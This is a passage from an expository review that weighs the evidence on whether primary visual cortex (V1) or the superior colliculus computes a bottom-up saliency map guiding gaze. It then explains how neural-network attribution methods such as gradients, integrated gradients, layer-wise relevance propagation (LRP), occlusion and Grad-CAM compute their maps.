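The rows for C, M, O and CMO together contain fifteen responses. The rows for CM, CO and MO contain the same fifteen, including the repeats. The shortest time in a group of searches is $f$ of the highest response in its rows, so the two groups must have the same distribution of shortest times:

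$$\min(\mathrm{RT}_{CMO}, \mathrm{RT}_C, \mathrm{RT}_M, \mathrm{RT}_O) \overset{d}{=} \min(\mathrm{RT}_{CM}, \mathrm{RT}_{CO}, \mathrm{RT}_{MO})$$

The $d$ means "equal in distribution". Once an experimenter has measured the other six kinds of search, the equation predicts the whole distribution of times for the triply unique bar without fitting any parameters.

The data came from an earlier experiment by Koene and Zhaoping. Observers saw 660 moving green or purple bars and pressed a key to report which half of the screen held the singleton. Each observer did about 300 trials with each kind of singleton. For all six observers who searched for the triply unique bar, the predicted and observed distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

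To check that their data could have revealed a difference, Zhaoping and Zhe tested three other equations that are just as complicated but hold only if V1 lacks certain two-feature neurons. They could reject two of these, one requiring V1 to have no colour-and-orientation neurons and one requiring it to have no motion-and-orientation neurons. They could not reject the third, which requires V1 to have no colour-and-motion neurons, and physiologists disagree about whether it has any. These results come from displays with a purple background. With a green background, people found colour singletons so quickly that there was little room for differences, and the same tests could rule out fewer of the wrong equations.

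Krummenacher and Müller's observers found targets unique in both colour and motion clearly faster than the race model allows. This is a problem for the V1 hypothesis if V1 has no neurons tuned to both colour and motion. Zhaoping and Zhe reply that those observers could use top-down attention because they could anticipate a red or moving target near the centre of a small display. Zhaoping and Zhe's own observers could not predict the feature or the location.

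The reaction times support a mechanism with V1's properties, but they cannot by themselves show which brain area is responsible. The next area, V2, seems to have neurons tuned to all three features. If these neurons controlled saliency, people should find the triply unique bar faster than predicted, unless the neurons respond weakly or escape the usual suppression. Zhaoping and Zhe concede that nobody has ruled out this possibility.

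### Invisible textures in the scanner

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for the saliency map directly, but a salient object also enters awareness, so activity in a brain area may reflect the viewer's recognition of the object instead of its saliency. Zhang, Zhaoping and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Neural Activities in V1 Create a Bottom-Up Saliency Map* (2012) by making the salient region invisible. They showed a texture of dim bars for 50 milliseconds, followed by a bright mask. A patch of four bars on the left or right differed in orientation from the rest by 7.5, 15, 30 or 90 degrees. The 22 participants had to guess which side the patch was on, and they were right about 50% of the time, which is chance.

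The patch still attracted attention. After the mask, two dots appeared briefly on one side, and participants judged whether the upper dot was to the left or right of the lower one. They were more accurate when the dots appeared where the patch had been. This cueing effect was absent at 7.5 degrees, significant at 15 and larger at 30, with no significant further increase at 90.

Fifteen of the participants also saw the masked textures without the dots and guessed the side of the patch while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The earliest component of the response grew with the difference in tilt. This component peaks about 72 milliseconds after the texture appears, and most researchers attribute it to V1. Ten participants had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The fMRI signal grew with the difference in tilt in V1 and in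 the next visual areas, V2, V3 and V4, but not in the intraparietal sulcus, the part of the parietal cortex where many researchers had placed the saliency map.

To distinguish V1 from other areas, Zhang and colleagues compared cueing effects and brain signals across participants. People with a larger cueing effect had a larger V1 signal, with a correlation of 0.75 at 15 degrees and 0.92 at 90 degrees. No other area showed a significant correlation. However, the correlations come from only ten people, and two of the study's 22 participants were authors. Even at 90 degrees, the correlation in V1 was only marginally higher than the one in V2 (p = 0.076). The study is stronger evidence against the parietal cortex than for V1 over its immediate neighbours.

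V1 neurons also respond especially well to small tilted bars, which might have biased the earlier result towards V1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Method to Study Bottom-up Visual Saliency and Its Neural Mechanism*, used invisible photographs instead. Zhaoping was not involved, although the study shares two authors with Zhang and colleagues. In the 11 participants with usable scanner data, the signal rose with saliency only in V1, and it again correlated with the cueing effect. Chen and colleagues chose the photographs using the program of Itti and colleagues, which adds feature maps together. Their result is therefore evidence about where the brain represents saliency, but it does not support the maximum rule over adding.

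### Which layers of the cortex carry the signal

In *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Zhaoping, used a more powerful 7-tesla scanner. Its resolution of 0.82 millimetres was fine enough to separate the deep, middle and superficial layers of the cortex. The layers with the strongest saliency signal should depend on where the signal originates. Signals from an earlier cortical area arrive mainly in the middle layers, while feedback from a later area arrives mainly in the deep and superficial ones. The connections through which V1 neurons influence one another are most abundant in the superficial layers.

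| Proposed source | Strongest signal in V1 | Strongest signal in parietal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | superficial layers | middle layers |
| Parietal cortex | deep and superficial layers | deep layers |
| Superior colliculus | middle layers | middle layers |

Liu and colleagues scanned 20 people while they counted faint dimmings of a cross at the centre of the screen. Below the cross appeared textures with a patch of four bars tilted differently from the rest, this time in full view. The counting task was hard enough that people got the exact number in only 32% of runs, so it should have left little attention for the textures. The researchers measured the saliency signal as the response to a patch tilted by 90 degrees minus the response to one tilted by 15 degrees. The signal was strongest in the superficial layers of V1 and the middle layers of the intraparietal sulcus, the pattern expected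 if V1 is the source.

Two further analyses were also consistent with the V1 hypothesis. In a separate test, the same people had to locate the patch at low contrast. Those who benefited more from the larger tilt tended to have a larger signal in superficial V1 (a correlation of 0.54), but not in V2 or the parietal cortex. The statistical coupling from superficial V1 to the middle parietal layers also grew significantly with saliency, whereas the effect of saliency on coupling from deep parietal layers to deep V1 did not quite reach significance (p = 0.055). This coupling is a correlation between signals over time, so it does not prove which area drives the other.

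Liu and colleagues give two possible reasons why they found a parietal signal and Zhang and colleagues did not. The older scanner used by Zhang and colleagues may have blurred the response to a small patch with the response to the bars around it. Or the signal may reach the parietal cortex only when people can see the texture. The two studies differ in both scanner and visibility, so comparing them can't show which reason is right. If the older scanner missed the signal, then its absence in 2012 is no evidence against a role for the parietal cortex. If visibility is the reason, the 2012 finding stands, since attention moved to the patch without any parietal response to it.

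The study has weak points. The response to the 15-degree patch was slightly lower than the response to no patch, which Liu and colleagues attribute to suppressed background responses within the same small volumes of tissue. Comparing the 90-degree patch with no patch gave a similar pattern across layers. The scan also did not include the superior colliculus, so the evidence against it as the source is indirect and depends on the textbook anatomy behind the table.

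### Lesions and inactivation

Researchers have also disabled brain areas, because correlations can't show that an area is necessary. Zhaoping's 2026 review describes monkeys that had learned to look at a spot of light in any of four corners of a screen. For weeks after researchers destroyed V1 on one side of the brain, the monkeys couldn't aim their eyes at a spot in the affected half of the visual field. They still made eye movements into that half, apparently from memory, but in random directions. According to the review, V1 is the only cortical area whose loss alone has this effect.

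Removing V1 is not a decisive test of whether it computes saliency, because V1 is the main route by which visual signals enter the cortex, and removing it also cuts off the input to almost everything behind it. When researchers silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus with a drug, neurons in the superior colliculus stopped responding to visual stimuli, but nobody concludes from this that the nucleus computes saliency, because it relays signals to V1. A more informative experiment would weaken only the inhibition between V1 neurons and leave their basic responses intact. If the hypothesis is right, monkeys should still be able to look at a single spot, but a tilted bar among vertical ones should no longer draw their gaze.

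Damage to a brain area is more informative when it leaves saliency intact. Zhaoping's review cites patients with parietal damage who searched for a vertical bar among tilted ones, with a conspicuous horizontal bar as a distractor. Their fastest first eye movements still tended to go to the distractor, even in the half of the visual field that the damage affected. Zhang and colleagues cite similar results for other areas. Damage to V4 impairs the selection of inconspicuous objects but not conspicuous ones, and damage to the frontal eye field barely affects eye movements to salient places. These areas do not seem necessary for saliency to attract gaze.

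Liu and colleagues, however, mention an experiment in which silencing the posterior parietal cortex of monkeys weakened the link between an image's saliency and the animals' behaviour. This might mean that the parietal cortex computes saliency, or that it receives saliency signals from elsewhere and uses them to guide behaviour.

### Contrary recordings and scans

Hegdé and Felleman made an early challenge to the hypothesis. They recorded from V1 neurons and found that targets which stand out did not always evoke stronger responses than targets which are hard to find. Zhaoping and May reply that the hypothesis concerns how the response to a target compares with responses to other items in the same image, not to targets in other images. A red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars is hard to find, but its varied neighbours suppress one another only weakly, so every response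 in that image may be high. Hegdé and Felleman did not record the responses to the other items, so their results neither contradict nor support the hypothesis.

In *How is visual salience computed in the brain?*, Veale, Hafed and Yoshida (2017) make a broader case against V1. They accept that suppression between similar neurons makes V1 respond strongly to an item that differs from those around it. But they count V1 as a set of feature maps, because each neuron still signals a particular feature. They place the saliency map itself in the superficial layers of the superior colliculus. They also point out that search times can match V1's properties without the map being in V1.

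Veale and colleagues cite an fMRI study in which the V1 signal followed luminance contrast rather than saliency. The two usually go together in photographs, so researchers who do not separate them can mistake one for the other. Veale and colleagues present the study by Chen and colleagues as a reply, but acknowledge that the results conflict. Both sides rely on blood signals, which are slow and pool the activity of many thousands of neurons, whereas the hypothesis concerns the highest neural response.

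### The superior colliculus

The most direct evidence for a saliency map in the colliculus comes from recordings in monkeys. *Superior colliculus neurons encode a visual saliency map during free viewing* (White, Berg and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from 60 neurons in the colliculus while three monkeys watched clips of natural scenes. A computer model calculated the saliency of whatever lay in each neuron's receptive field. Of 34 neurons in the superficial layers, 27 fired faster when that saliency was higher. On average, they did so whether the monkey was about to look toward the place or away from it, and whichever feature made the place salient. Neurons in the intermediate layers tracked saliency only when the monkey was about to look at their receptive field.

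This is what a saliency map should look like, and the evidence comes from moving natural scenes rather than arrays of bars. But V1 sends fibres straight to these superficial layers, so the neurons might be passing on a map that V1 has already computed. White and colleagues argue that the signals are unlikely to come from the frontal or parietal cortex, which do not project there, but that argument does not apply to V1, and they did not record from V1 in this study. They also defined saliency with a model descended from that of Itti, a co-author, so both sides have tested theories with the help of the people who proposed them.

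The timing of saliency signals could show whether they arise first in V1 or in the colliculus. A separate 2017 study by White, Kan, Itti and colleagues reported that these signals appeared in the colliculus after about 65 milliseconds and in V1 after about 139. If that order holds in general, the colliculus cannot be reading a saliency map from V1. In her 2026 review, Zhaoping contrasts this result with the recordings in which V1 signalled an odd bar within 40 to 60 milliseconds, and calls for replications. She argued in 2022 that a signal at 40 milliseconds is too early to be feedback from the colliculus or the parietal cortex. The two sets of recordings used different monkeys and different tasks, and the difference of some 80 milliseconds in V1 is too large to attribute to noise. The timing evidence will not firmly support either side until someone records both structures with both kinds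 of display.

Veale and colleagues rely more on evidence from monkeys that have lost V1. Yoshida and others tracked the eyes of such monkeys as they looked freely at scenes, and compared their gaze with a saliency model's predictions. The monkeys' gaze still followed saliency due to brightness, colour and movement, but no longer followed saliency due to orientation. So some route that bypasses V1 can guide gaze to salient places.

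That seems to contradict the finding that monkeys could not aim at a spot of light. Zhaoping's explanation is that this kind of vision returns only after months or years, once the brain has reorganised. If so, the monkeys that recovered show what the colliculus can learn to do without V1, which may differ from what it does in a healthy monkey. Silencing the geniculate nucleus supports her explanation, because the colliculus did not respond even though it still had its direct input from the retina. But this is evidence only against the idea that the colliculus computes saliency from retinal input alone. Veale and colleagues also allow that V1 sends feature signals to the colliculus, which could combine them into a saliency map. Silencing the geniculate nucleus would abolish that map too.

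Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Veale and colleagues require that the neurons of a saliency map not be tuned to particular features, which excludes V1 by definition, while the V1 hypothesis requires only that whatever reads the map ignore the features. The factual question is whether the colliculus selects the strongest V1 response or adds up signals for different features. The experiments with overlaid textures favour the strongest response, wherever in the brain the comparison takes place.

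Zhaoping agrees that the colliculus's counterpart computes saliency in fish and frogs, which have no developed V1, and suggests that this computation moved to V1 during evolution. In archerfish, neurons in this structure suppress one another when they prefer similar motion, much as V1 neurons do in monkeys. The monkey colliculus may have kept some ability to compute saliency, in which case it and V1 could both contribute.

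## How goals and recognition take over from V1 saliency

V1 receives feedback from later visual areas, so its responses can change when an animal has a reason to look for something. Researchers looking for a saliency map unaffected by goals therefore have to examine the earliest part of the response, before feedback arrives. Finding the map there would still leave open how much it controls the eyes. V1 might compute saliency regardless of what the viewer wants, while the viewer's goals determine whether it affects eye movements.

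### Early and late responses in V1

Yan, Zhaoping and Wu Li (2018), in *Bottom-up saliency and top-down learning in the primary visual cortex of monkeys*, recorded from V1 in two monkeys as they learned to find a tilted bar. Two patches of bars appeared on opposite sides of the point where the monkey was looking. One patch contained a bar tilted 15 to 90 degrees from the rest, and the monkey had 800 milliseconds to look at it. Before this training, the researchers had recorded responses to such displays while the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a central point.

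Orientation tuning alone could make a neuron's response grow with the difference in tilt between a bar and the background bars, because turning the bar also moves it towards or away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Such growth is therefore not enough to show saliency. Yan and colleagues averaged the responses of neurons that preferred orientations about 45 degrees to either side of the background, so that the effects of tuning largely cancelled out. From its start, about 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, the average response still grew with the difference in tilt, even though the monkeys had never done the task.

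When the monkeys began searching for the bar, a second component appeared about 40 milliseconds after the first. Responses before 80 milliseconds hardly changed, but those between 80 and 200 milliseconds rose sharply and depended strongly on the difference in tilt. Late responses to the background bars fell as the target's tilt increased, which made the target stand out further. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify from V1 responses which patch held the target. Over the monkeys' ten or eleven days of practice, the classifier became more accurate using the late responses but not the early ones.

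To relate these responses to behaviour, the researchers divided the trials for each target into better and worse ones, based on whether the monkey found the bar and how fast. In the first three days, performance depended mainly on the responses at 100 to 200 milliseconds. A stronger response at 40 to 60 milliseconds was associated with better performance only if the bar differed by at least 60 degrees. By the last three days, the association between the early response and performance had become stronger and also held for smaller differences, while the association with the later response had weakened and remained significant only for differences of 45 degrees or less. Practice thus tied the early response more closely to the eye movement without changing the response itself. Zhaoping suspects that something similar happened to the people who searched for pairs of disks, since they told her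 that the search was effortful at first and later became reflexive.

These are correlations, and a more alert monkey might have both stronger V1 responses and faster eye movements. But alertness alone would not easily explain why the early link at first held only for the most conspicuous bars.

It is also unclear whether the late component depends on doing the task or on having learned it. Zhaoping describes it as present only during the task. It was absent when the monkeys merely held their gaze, but they did that comparison task only before training.

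### Learned pop-out

An older experiment includes the missing condition, though with different images. In *Neural activity in early visual cortex reflects behavioral experience*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2002) showed two monkeys arrays of shaded disks. The shading made one disk look like a bump and the others like hollows, or the reverse. People find the odd disk at once, but they are much slower when the disks are half white and half black, although these have more contrast. During the main recordings, before and after training, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, and the disks did not affect their reward.

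Before training, V1 neurons barely distinguished an odd shaded disk from a uniform array. After the monkeys had learned to look for the odd disk, the neurons responded more strongly to it, starting about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. The monkeys were not searching at the time, so a late response of this kind can outlast the task that produced it. Lee and colleagues also had one monkey practise on a single type of odd disk for 30 sessions, which led its V1 neurons to favour that type. The preferences lasted through a break of one to two months.

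In a final test, the monkeys had to watch for a faint dot that flashed far from the odd disk, which was so hard that they succeeded only half the time. Several of the V1 effects then disappeared, so the trained monkeys may have been attending to the odd disk out of habit whenever nothing else occupied them. Such habits do not fit obviously into the usual division between stimulus and goals, because no current goal requires them and the image alone does not explain them.

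The shaded disks also set a limit on the V1 hypothesis. They stand out to people, but V1's early responses did not single them out. V2 neurons distinguished most of the disks before any training, and the effect in V2 was 1.5 to 2 times as large as in V1. Lee and colleagues suggest that V1 gets this information through feedback from V2 or higher areas. One can fairly reply that the V1 hypothesis concerns simple features such as tilt and colour, but then some of what catches the eye in an ordinary scene may not come from V1's own map.

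### When the salient item is a distraction

In the experiments so far, the monkeys had to look at the salient item, so saliency and goals favoured the same location. *Inversion of pop-out for a distracting feature dimension in monkey visual cortex* (Klink, Teeuwen and colleagues, 2023) put the two in conflict. Two monkeys saw six shapes in a ring and had to look at the odd one, either a circle among squares or a square among circles. One of the other shapes had a unique colour, red among green or green among red. Its colour, shape and position were unpredictable, but it was never the target.

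After long training, the two monkeys looked at the target on 69% and 78% of trials. The uniquely coloured item attracted only 2% of their choices, compared with roughly 7% and 5% for each of the four ordinary distractors, so they had learned to avoid the most conspicuous item. But among the fastest eighth of eye movements, a significantly larger share went to the uniquely coloured item, and within a brief range of reaction times one monkey chose it more often than the target.

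Klink and colleagues recorded from V4, a later visual area that processes colour and shape. Even on trials where the monkey chose correctly, the coloured item evoked a stronger response than the ordinary distractors in the first 100 milliseconds after the display appeared. The response to the target rose above the others at about 112 milliseconds, and the response to the coloured item fell below that to the ordinary distractors at about 158 milliseconds. Zhaoping interprets the early boost as V1's saliency signal passed forward to V4, and the later drop as top-down suppression. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, but Klink and colleagues did not record from V1.

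The suppression depends on what the monkeys have learned. In earlier experiments with a distractor of fixed colour, neurons in the parietal and frontal cortex responded less to it than to ordinary items, with no initial boost. Klink and colleagues attribute the difference to predictability, but the earlier recordings also came from different brain areas. In another study of V4, monkeys searched for an odd colour in some blocks of trials and an odd shape in others. V4 neurons still responded more to the irrelevant odd item than to the ordinary distractors, and it also attracted more of the monkeys' errors.

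### Capture without awareness, and without spare attention

Hsieh, Colas and Kanwisher (2011) conclude in *Unconscious pop-out* that an unseen salient item captures attention only if top-down attention is available, even though people can hardly decide to look for something they do not see. They showed people displays in which one item differed from the rest, and kept the displays from reaching awareness. People afterwards judged the orientation of a stimulus more accurately when it appeared where the odd item had been, so the unseen item had attracted their attention. This advantage disappeared when they had to attend to a rapid stream of other images at the same time.

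This is a problem for the view that saliency works like a reflex. It is less clearly a problem for the V1 hypothesis, because V1 could have computed the saliency map without the map affecting attention. Liu and colleagues found a saliency signal in V1 while people did a difficult counting task, but they did not test whether attention moved to the salient patch. Hsieh and colleagues measured whether attention moved, but did not measure V1 activity. Their displays were also invisible, while those of Liu and colleagues were visible. An experiment that measured both V1 activity and attention during the same distracting task would show whether the signal failed to arise or arose without moving attention.

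Hsieh (2017), in *Behavioral Influences and Temporal Dynamics of Unconscious Salience Processing*, later reported that unseen odd items also affect the direction and timing of eye movements. Scalp recordings showed their effect at the front of the head before the back, whereas a signal that starts in V1 should appear at the back first. Scalp electrodes locate brain activity only roughly, though, so this is weaker evidence than recordings from inside the cortex.

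Visible items do not always capture attention. *Stimulus Saliency Modulates Pre-Attentive Processing Speed in Human Visual Cortex* describes an experiment by Eimer and Kiss in which an oddly coloured item appeared just before the target and gave no clue to the target's position. The item produced the electrical sign of a shift of attention when people were looking for an odd colour, but not when the target was the only item to appear. Other researchers hold that such capture is automatic. *Visual Selection*, a review that takes this view, describes bottom-up attention as controlled from outside the person, with attention going immediately to certain stimuli. Klink's results suggest that the disagreement may be partly about timing, since an item can evoke a strong response for a few tens of milliseconds without affecting most of the eye movements that follow.

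### How soon saliency stops predicting gaze

Donk and van Zoest (2008), in *Effects of salience are short-lived*, made saliency itself the goal of the task. Each display contained two items with odd orientations, and people had to look at the more salient one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hey, Look at That!* They were accurate when they moved their eyes quickly but did no better than chance when they took longer, even though the display had not changed and they were still trying.

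People choose when to move their eyes, so slow trials might be the ones on which they were confused. A second task makes that explanation less likely. People judged which item was more salient and gave a manual response, and they were more accurate after a brief display than after a long one. Donk and van Zoest conclude that the visual system represents saliency only briefly after an image appears.

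The fading need not happen in V1. In the monkeys studied by Yan and colleagues, V1 responses still reflected the difference in tilt 100 to 200 milliseconds after the display appeared, though the monkeys were searching for the tilted bar, and this task may have prolonged the signal. Researchers also disagree about how long the effects of saliency last. *Effects of salience are both short- and long-lived* gives a typical duration of less than 150 milliseconds but notes possible exceptions in research on decisions. Constant and Liesefeld (2023) argue the opposite in *Effects of salience are long-lived and stubborn*, so 150 milliseconds should not be treated as a constant.

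Photographs are a harder test because they contain recognisable objects. Einhäuser, Spain and Perona (2008), in *Objects predict fixations better than early saliency*, proposed that people look at interesting objects and that saliency programs succeed only because objects tend to have conspicuous features. Borji, Sihite and Itti later reanalysed the data and found that newer saliency programs predicted fixations better than the simple object map did.

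In *Overt attention in natural scenes* (2015), Stoll, Thrun and colleagues answered the reanalysis with a better object map. The old map assumed that people look equally often at every part of an object, but they prefer its middle. The new map gave every object the same total weight, spread in a bell shape around its centre with a standard deviation of 29% of the object's width and 34% of its height. It predicted where 24 people looked in 72 photographs about as well as the best saliency program from the reanalysis.

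A tie cannot show whether people were looking at objects or at conspicuous features, because the two are mostly in the same places. So the researchers reduced the colour and contrast of the objects in the photographs, making the objects less salient but still recognisable. The object map then predicted gaze significantly better than the saliency program, both for eight people who had to name objects and for another eight who simply looked.

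The result is evidence against a particular program rather than against V1, because nobody measured V1's responses. The object map relies on people having already named and outlined the objects, so it is not a mechanism. Still, contrast is usually highest at an object's edges, while people look near its middle. That would also be hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the V1 map, in which gaze goes to the place with the highest response.

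Early eye movements can also be independent of the task without being due to saliency. In *Task-dependence in scene perception*, Backhaus, Engbert and colleagues (2020) showed 32 students photographs for eight seconds each and asked them to count people, count animals, guess the time of day or guess the country. At first the students tended to look near the centre of the picture whatever the task, and this tendency differed between tasks only later. The initial habit of looking near the centre depends on neither the viewer's goals nor the picture's content, so saliency does not explain it.

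### Looking and seeing

Zhaoping divides vision into looking, which selects parts of the scene, and seeing, which recognises what is there. Saliency briefly guides the first eye movements, which give recognition something to work on. What the viewer recognises then guides later movements. Her review cites patients with visual agnosia, who cannot recognise objects by sight. Their gaze patterns are normal at first but abnormal later, as expected if only the later eye movements depend on recognition.

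In Zhaoping's account, the brain starts discarding information as soon as signals leave V1. This would explain how an item can attract gaze because of its eye of origin even though the viewer cannot tell which eye received it. It also means later areas sometimes have too little information to identify what is in view. Zhaoping proposes that these areas then send feedback to V1 to retrieve the missing details, and that this feedback mostly concerns the centre of the visual field. On this view, peripheral vision is mainly for deciding where to look next.

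An illusion shows how the query would work. As in the search for pairs of disks, a white disk directly above a black one excites the same V1 neuron as a horizontal pair of white disks or of black disks. Suppose that only this neuron's response, $r_a$, reaches the later areas. They have three hypotheses $H_i$ about the image (a vertical mixed pair, a horizontal black pair and a horizontal white pair), and the probability of each orientation is

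$$p(\text{orientation} \mid r_a) = \sum_i p(\text{orientation} \mid H_i)\, p(H_i \mid r_a)$$

If the three hypotheses are equally probable, "horizontal" has a two-thirds probability and the viewer reports the wrong orientation. Feedback can correct this by checking two other V1 neurons, which would respond to same-coloured pairs. Neither responds, which rules out both horizontal hypotheses and leaves the correct one. Zhaoping predicted that people would see the illusion in peripheral vision, where this feedback check is missing, and lose it when they look straight at the disks. Experiments have confirmed the peripheral illusion.

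A related illusion provides a more direct test of the feedback. Pairs of dots that are black in one eye and white in the other make V1 neurons signal a false depth, which people normally see only in peripheral vision. They also see it in central vision when a second image quickly follows the first, which should interrupt the feedback. The second image may disturb other processing too, so this does not prove that there is a query. Separate support comes from marmosets, in which Zhaoping and two colleagues found that the feedback fibres are about ten times denser in the part of V1 that represents central vision than in the part for the periphery. However, the density of the fibres does not show what they carry. One untested prediction is that blocking the feedback should make objects in central vision hard to recognise among close neighbours, as they are in the periphery.

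If this account is right, the saliency map leaves out information that recognition needs. In the disk example, the viewer's report depends on the neuron's preferred feature, which the map ignores, and on two neurons that did not fire. The same peak response could precede a report of "horizontal" or "vertical", depending on whether feedback reached V1.

A V1 map can therefore explain an early shift of gaze, but not what the viewer reports after it. It might explain why a patient with agnosia and a healthy viewer both looked first at the lantern of a lighthouse, but not why only the healthy viewer called the building a lighthouse. Gaze can still affect the report indirectly. For example, people can see a Necker cube, which is a line drawing, in two ways, and looking at a particular part makes one interpretation more likely. Zhaoping leaves open whether early gaze shifts caused by saliency have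 lasting effects of this kind on how people explore a scene.

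## What attribution maps of neural networks compute

Engineers compute attribution maps to explain a network's answer, whereas a V1 map could at best explain a viewer's gaze. An attribution map scores how much each part of the input matters to the answer, but "matters" can mean different things. A pixel may matter because a small change to it would change the network's output, because it accounts for part of that output, or because the output would drop without it. These can differ even in tiny models, so two methods may disagree about an image even if neither contains a mistake.

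### How sensitive the score is

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, whose score for class $c$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$$

where $I$ is the image written as a long list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds one weight per pixel and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of a weight indicates how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

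$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. A colour pixel has three values, each with its own gradient, and the map keeps the largest absolute gradient, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$. The V1 rule also takes a maximum over features at each location, but it compares responses to the image as it is, whereas the map compares how much changing each colour value would affect the network's output.

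In a linear model the gradient is the same for every image, so the gradient map does not depend on the pixel values, as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster. The gradient map marks the pixels one would change to make the picture more or less rooster-like to the network, which are not necessarily the pixels that led the network to classify it as a rooster.

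The gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although only $x$ could have raised the output.

### How much of the score each input accounts for

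*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls the gradient a local method because it concerns tiny changes around the actual image. Global methods measure an input's effect relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. The simplest of them multiplies the gradient by the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

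These products add up to the score, apart from the constant, in a linear model but usually not in a deep network. For the flat function at $x = 2$, the product is still zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. With $x'$ as the baseline and $F$ as the network's output, the value for input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

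For a photograph, this means starting with a black image and fading in the real one. The program computes the gradient at each step (typically 20 to 300 steps), averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

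The values always add up to the difference the baseline makes:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

At each point on the path, the score changes by the sum of the changes due to the individual pixels. Adding up each pixel's changes over the whole path therefore divides the total change in the score among the pixels.

The division of credit among inputs depends on the baseline, and different divisions can be valid. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the function $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1. From a baseline of $(0,0)$, each input gets half the credit. From $(1,0)$, the second input gets all of it because only that input changed. With a black baseline, black pixels don't change along the path, so they get exactly zero credit. If a network recognised penguins by their black backs, the map would leave the backs blank.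 Some researchers instead use a blurred image or an average over many training images.

Even with a fixed baseline, there are several reasonable ways to divide the total. Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and average each input's effect on the output over every possible order. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path, while Shapley values give half each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

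They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It proves four new versions, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a restricted class that meets a given set of requirements. Such a proof is a good reason to use integrated gradients if one wants those requirements met, but it can't show that an engineer's question calls for them.

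### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up the score, but it needs no path of intermediate images. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as the "relevance" of the output neuron and pass it back one layer at a time. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feeds neuron $k$ through a weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

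$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose neuron $k$ has a relevance of 3, and its three inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1 to its total of 6. The inputs receive relevances of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 3. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevances it receives from them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of the pixels sum to the score. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

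A map can have the correct total without being meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints rather than one algorithm, and different rules that satisfy the constraints can produce different maps. The rule above is numerically unstable when its denominator is close to zero, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator.

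According to Sarpong and Commey, that variant reduces to a much simpler method, gradient times input, in a ReLU network without added constants. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero.

### Covering the image, and Grad-CAM

Occlusion asks the question most people would think of first. Cover a patch $p$ and see how far the score falls:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

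In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely label became "tennis ball".

This method works without access to the inside of the network, but it can miss objects that matter. If either of two objects would be enough for the classification, covering only one changes nothing, so both get a zero on the map. The result can also depend on what fills the covered patch, and this choice complicates tests of attribution maps too.

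Grad-CAM, which Müller and colleagues used on the lighthouse photographs, works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. That layer contains many feature maps, each a grid recording where in the image one detector responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first calculate how much each feature map $A^k$ matters to the class score $y^c$, by averaging the gradient over the grid's $Z$ positions:

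$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

They then add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

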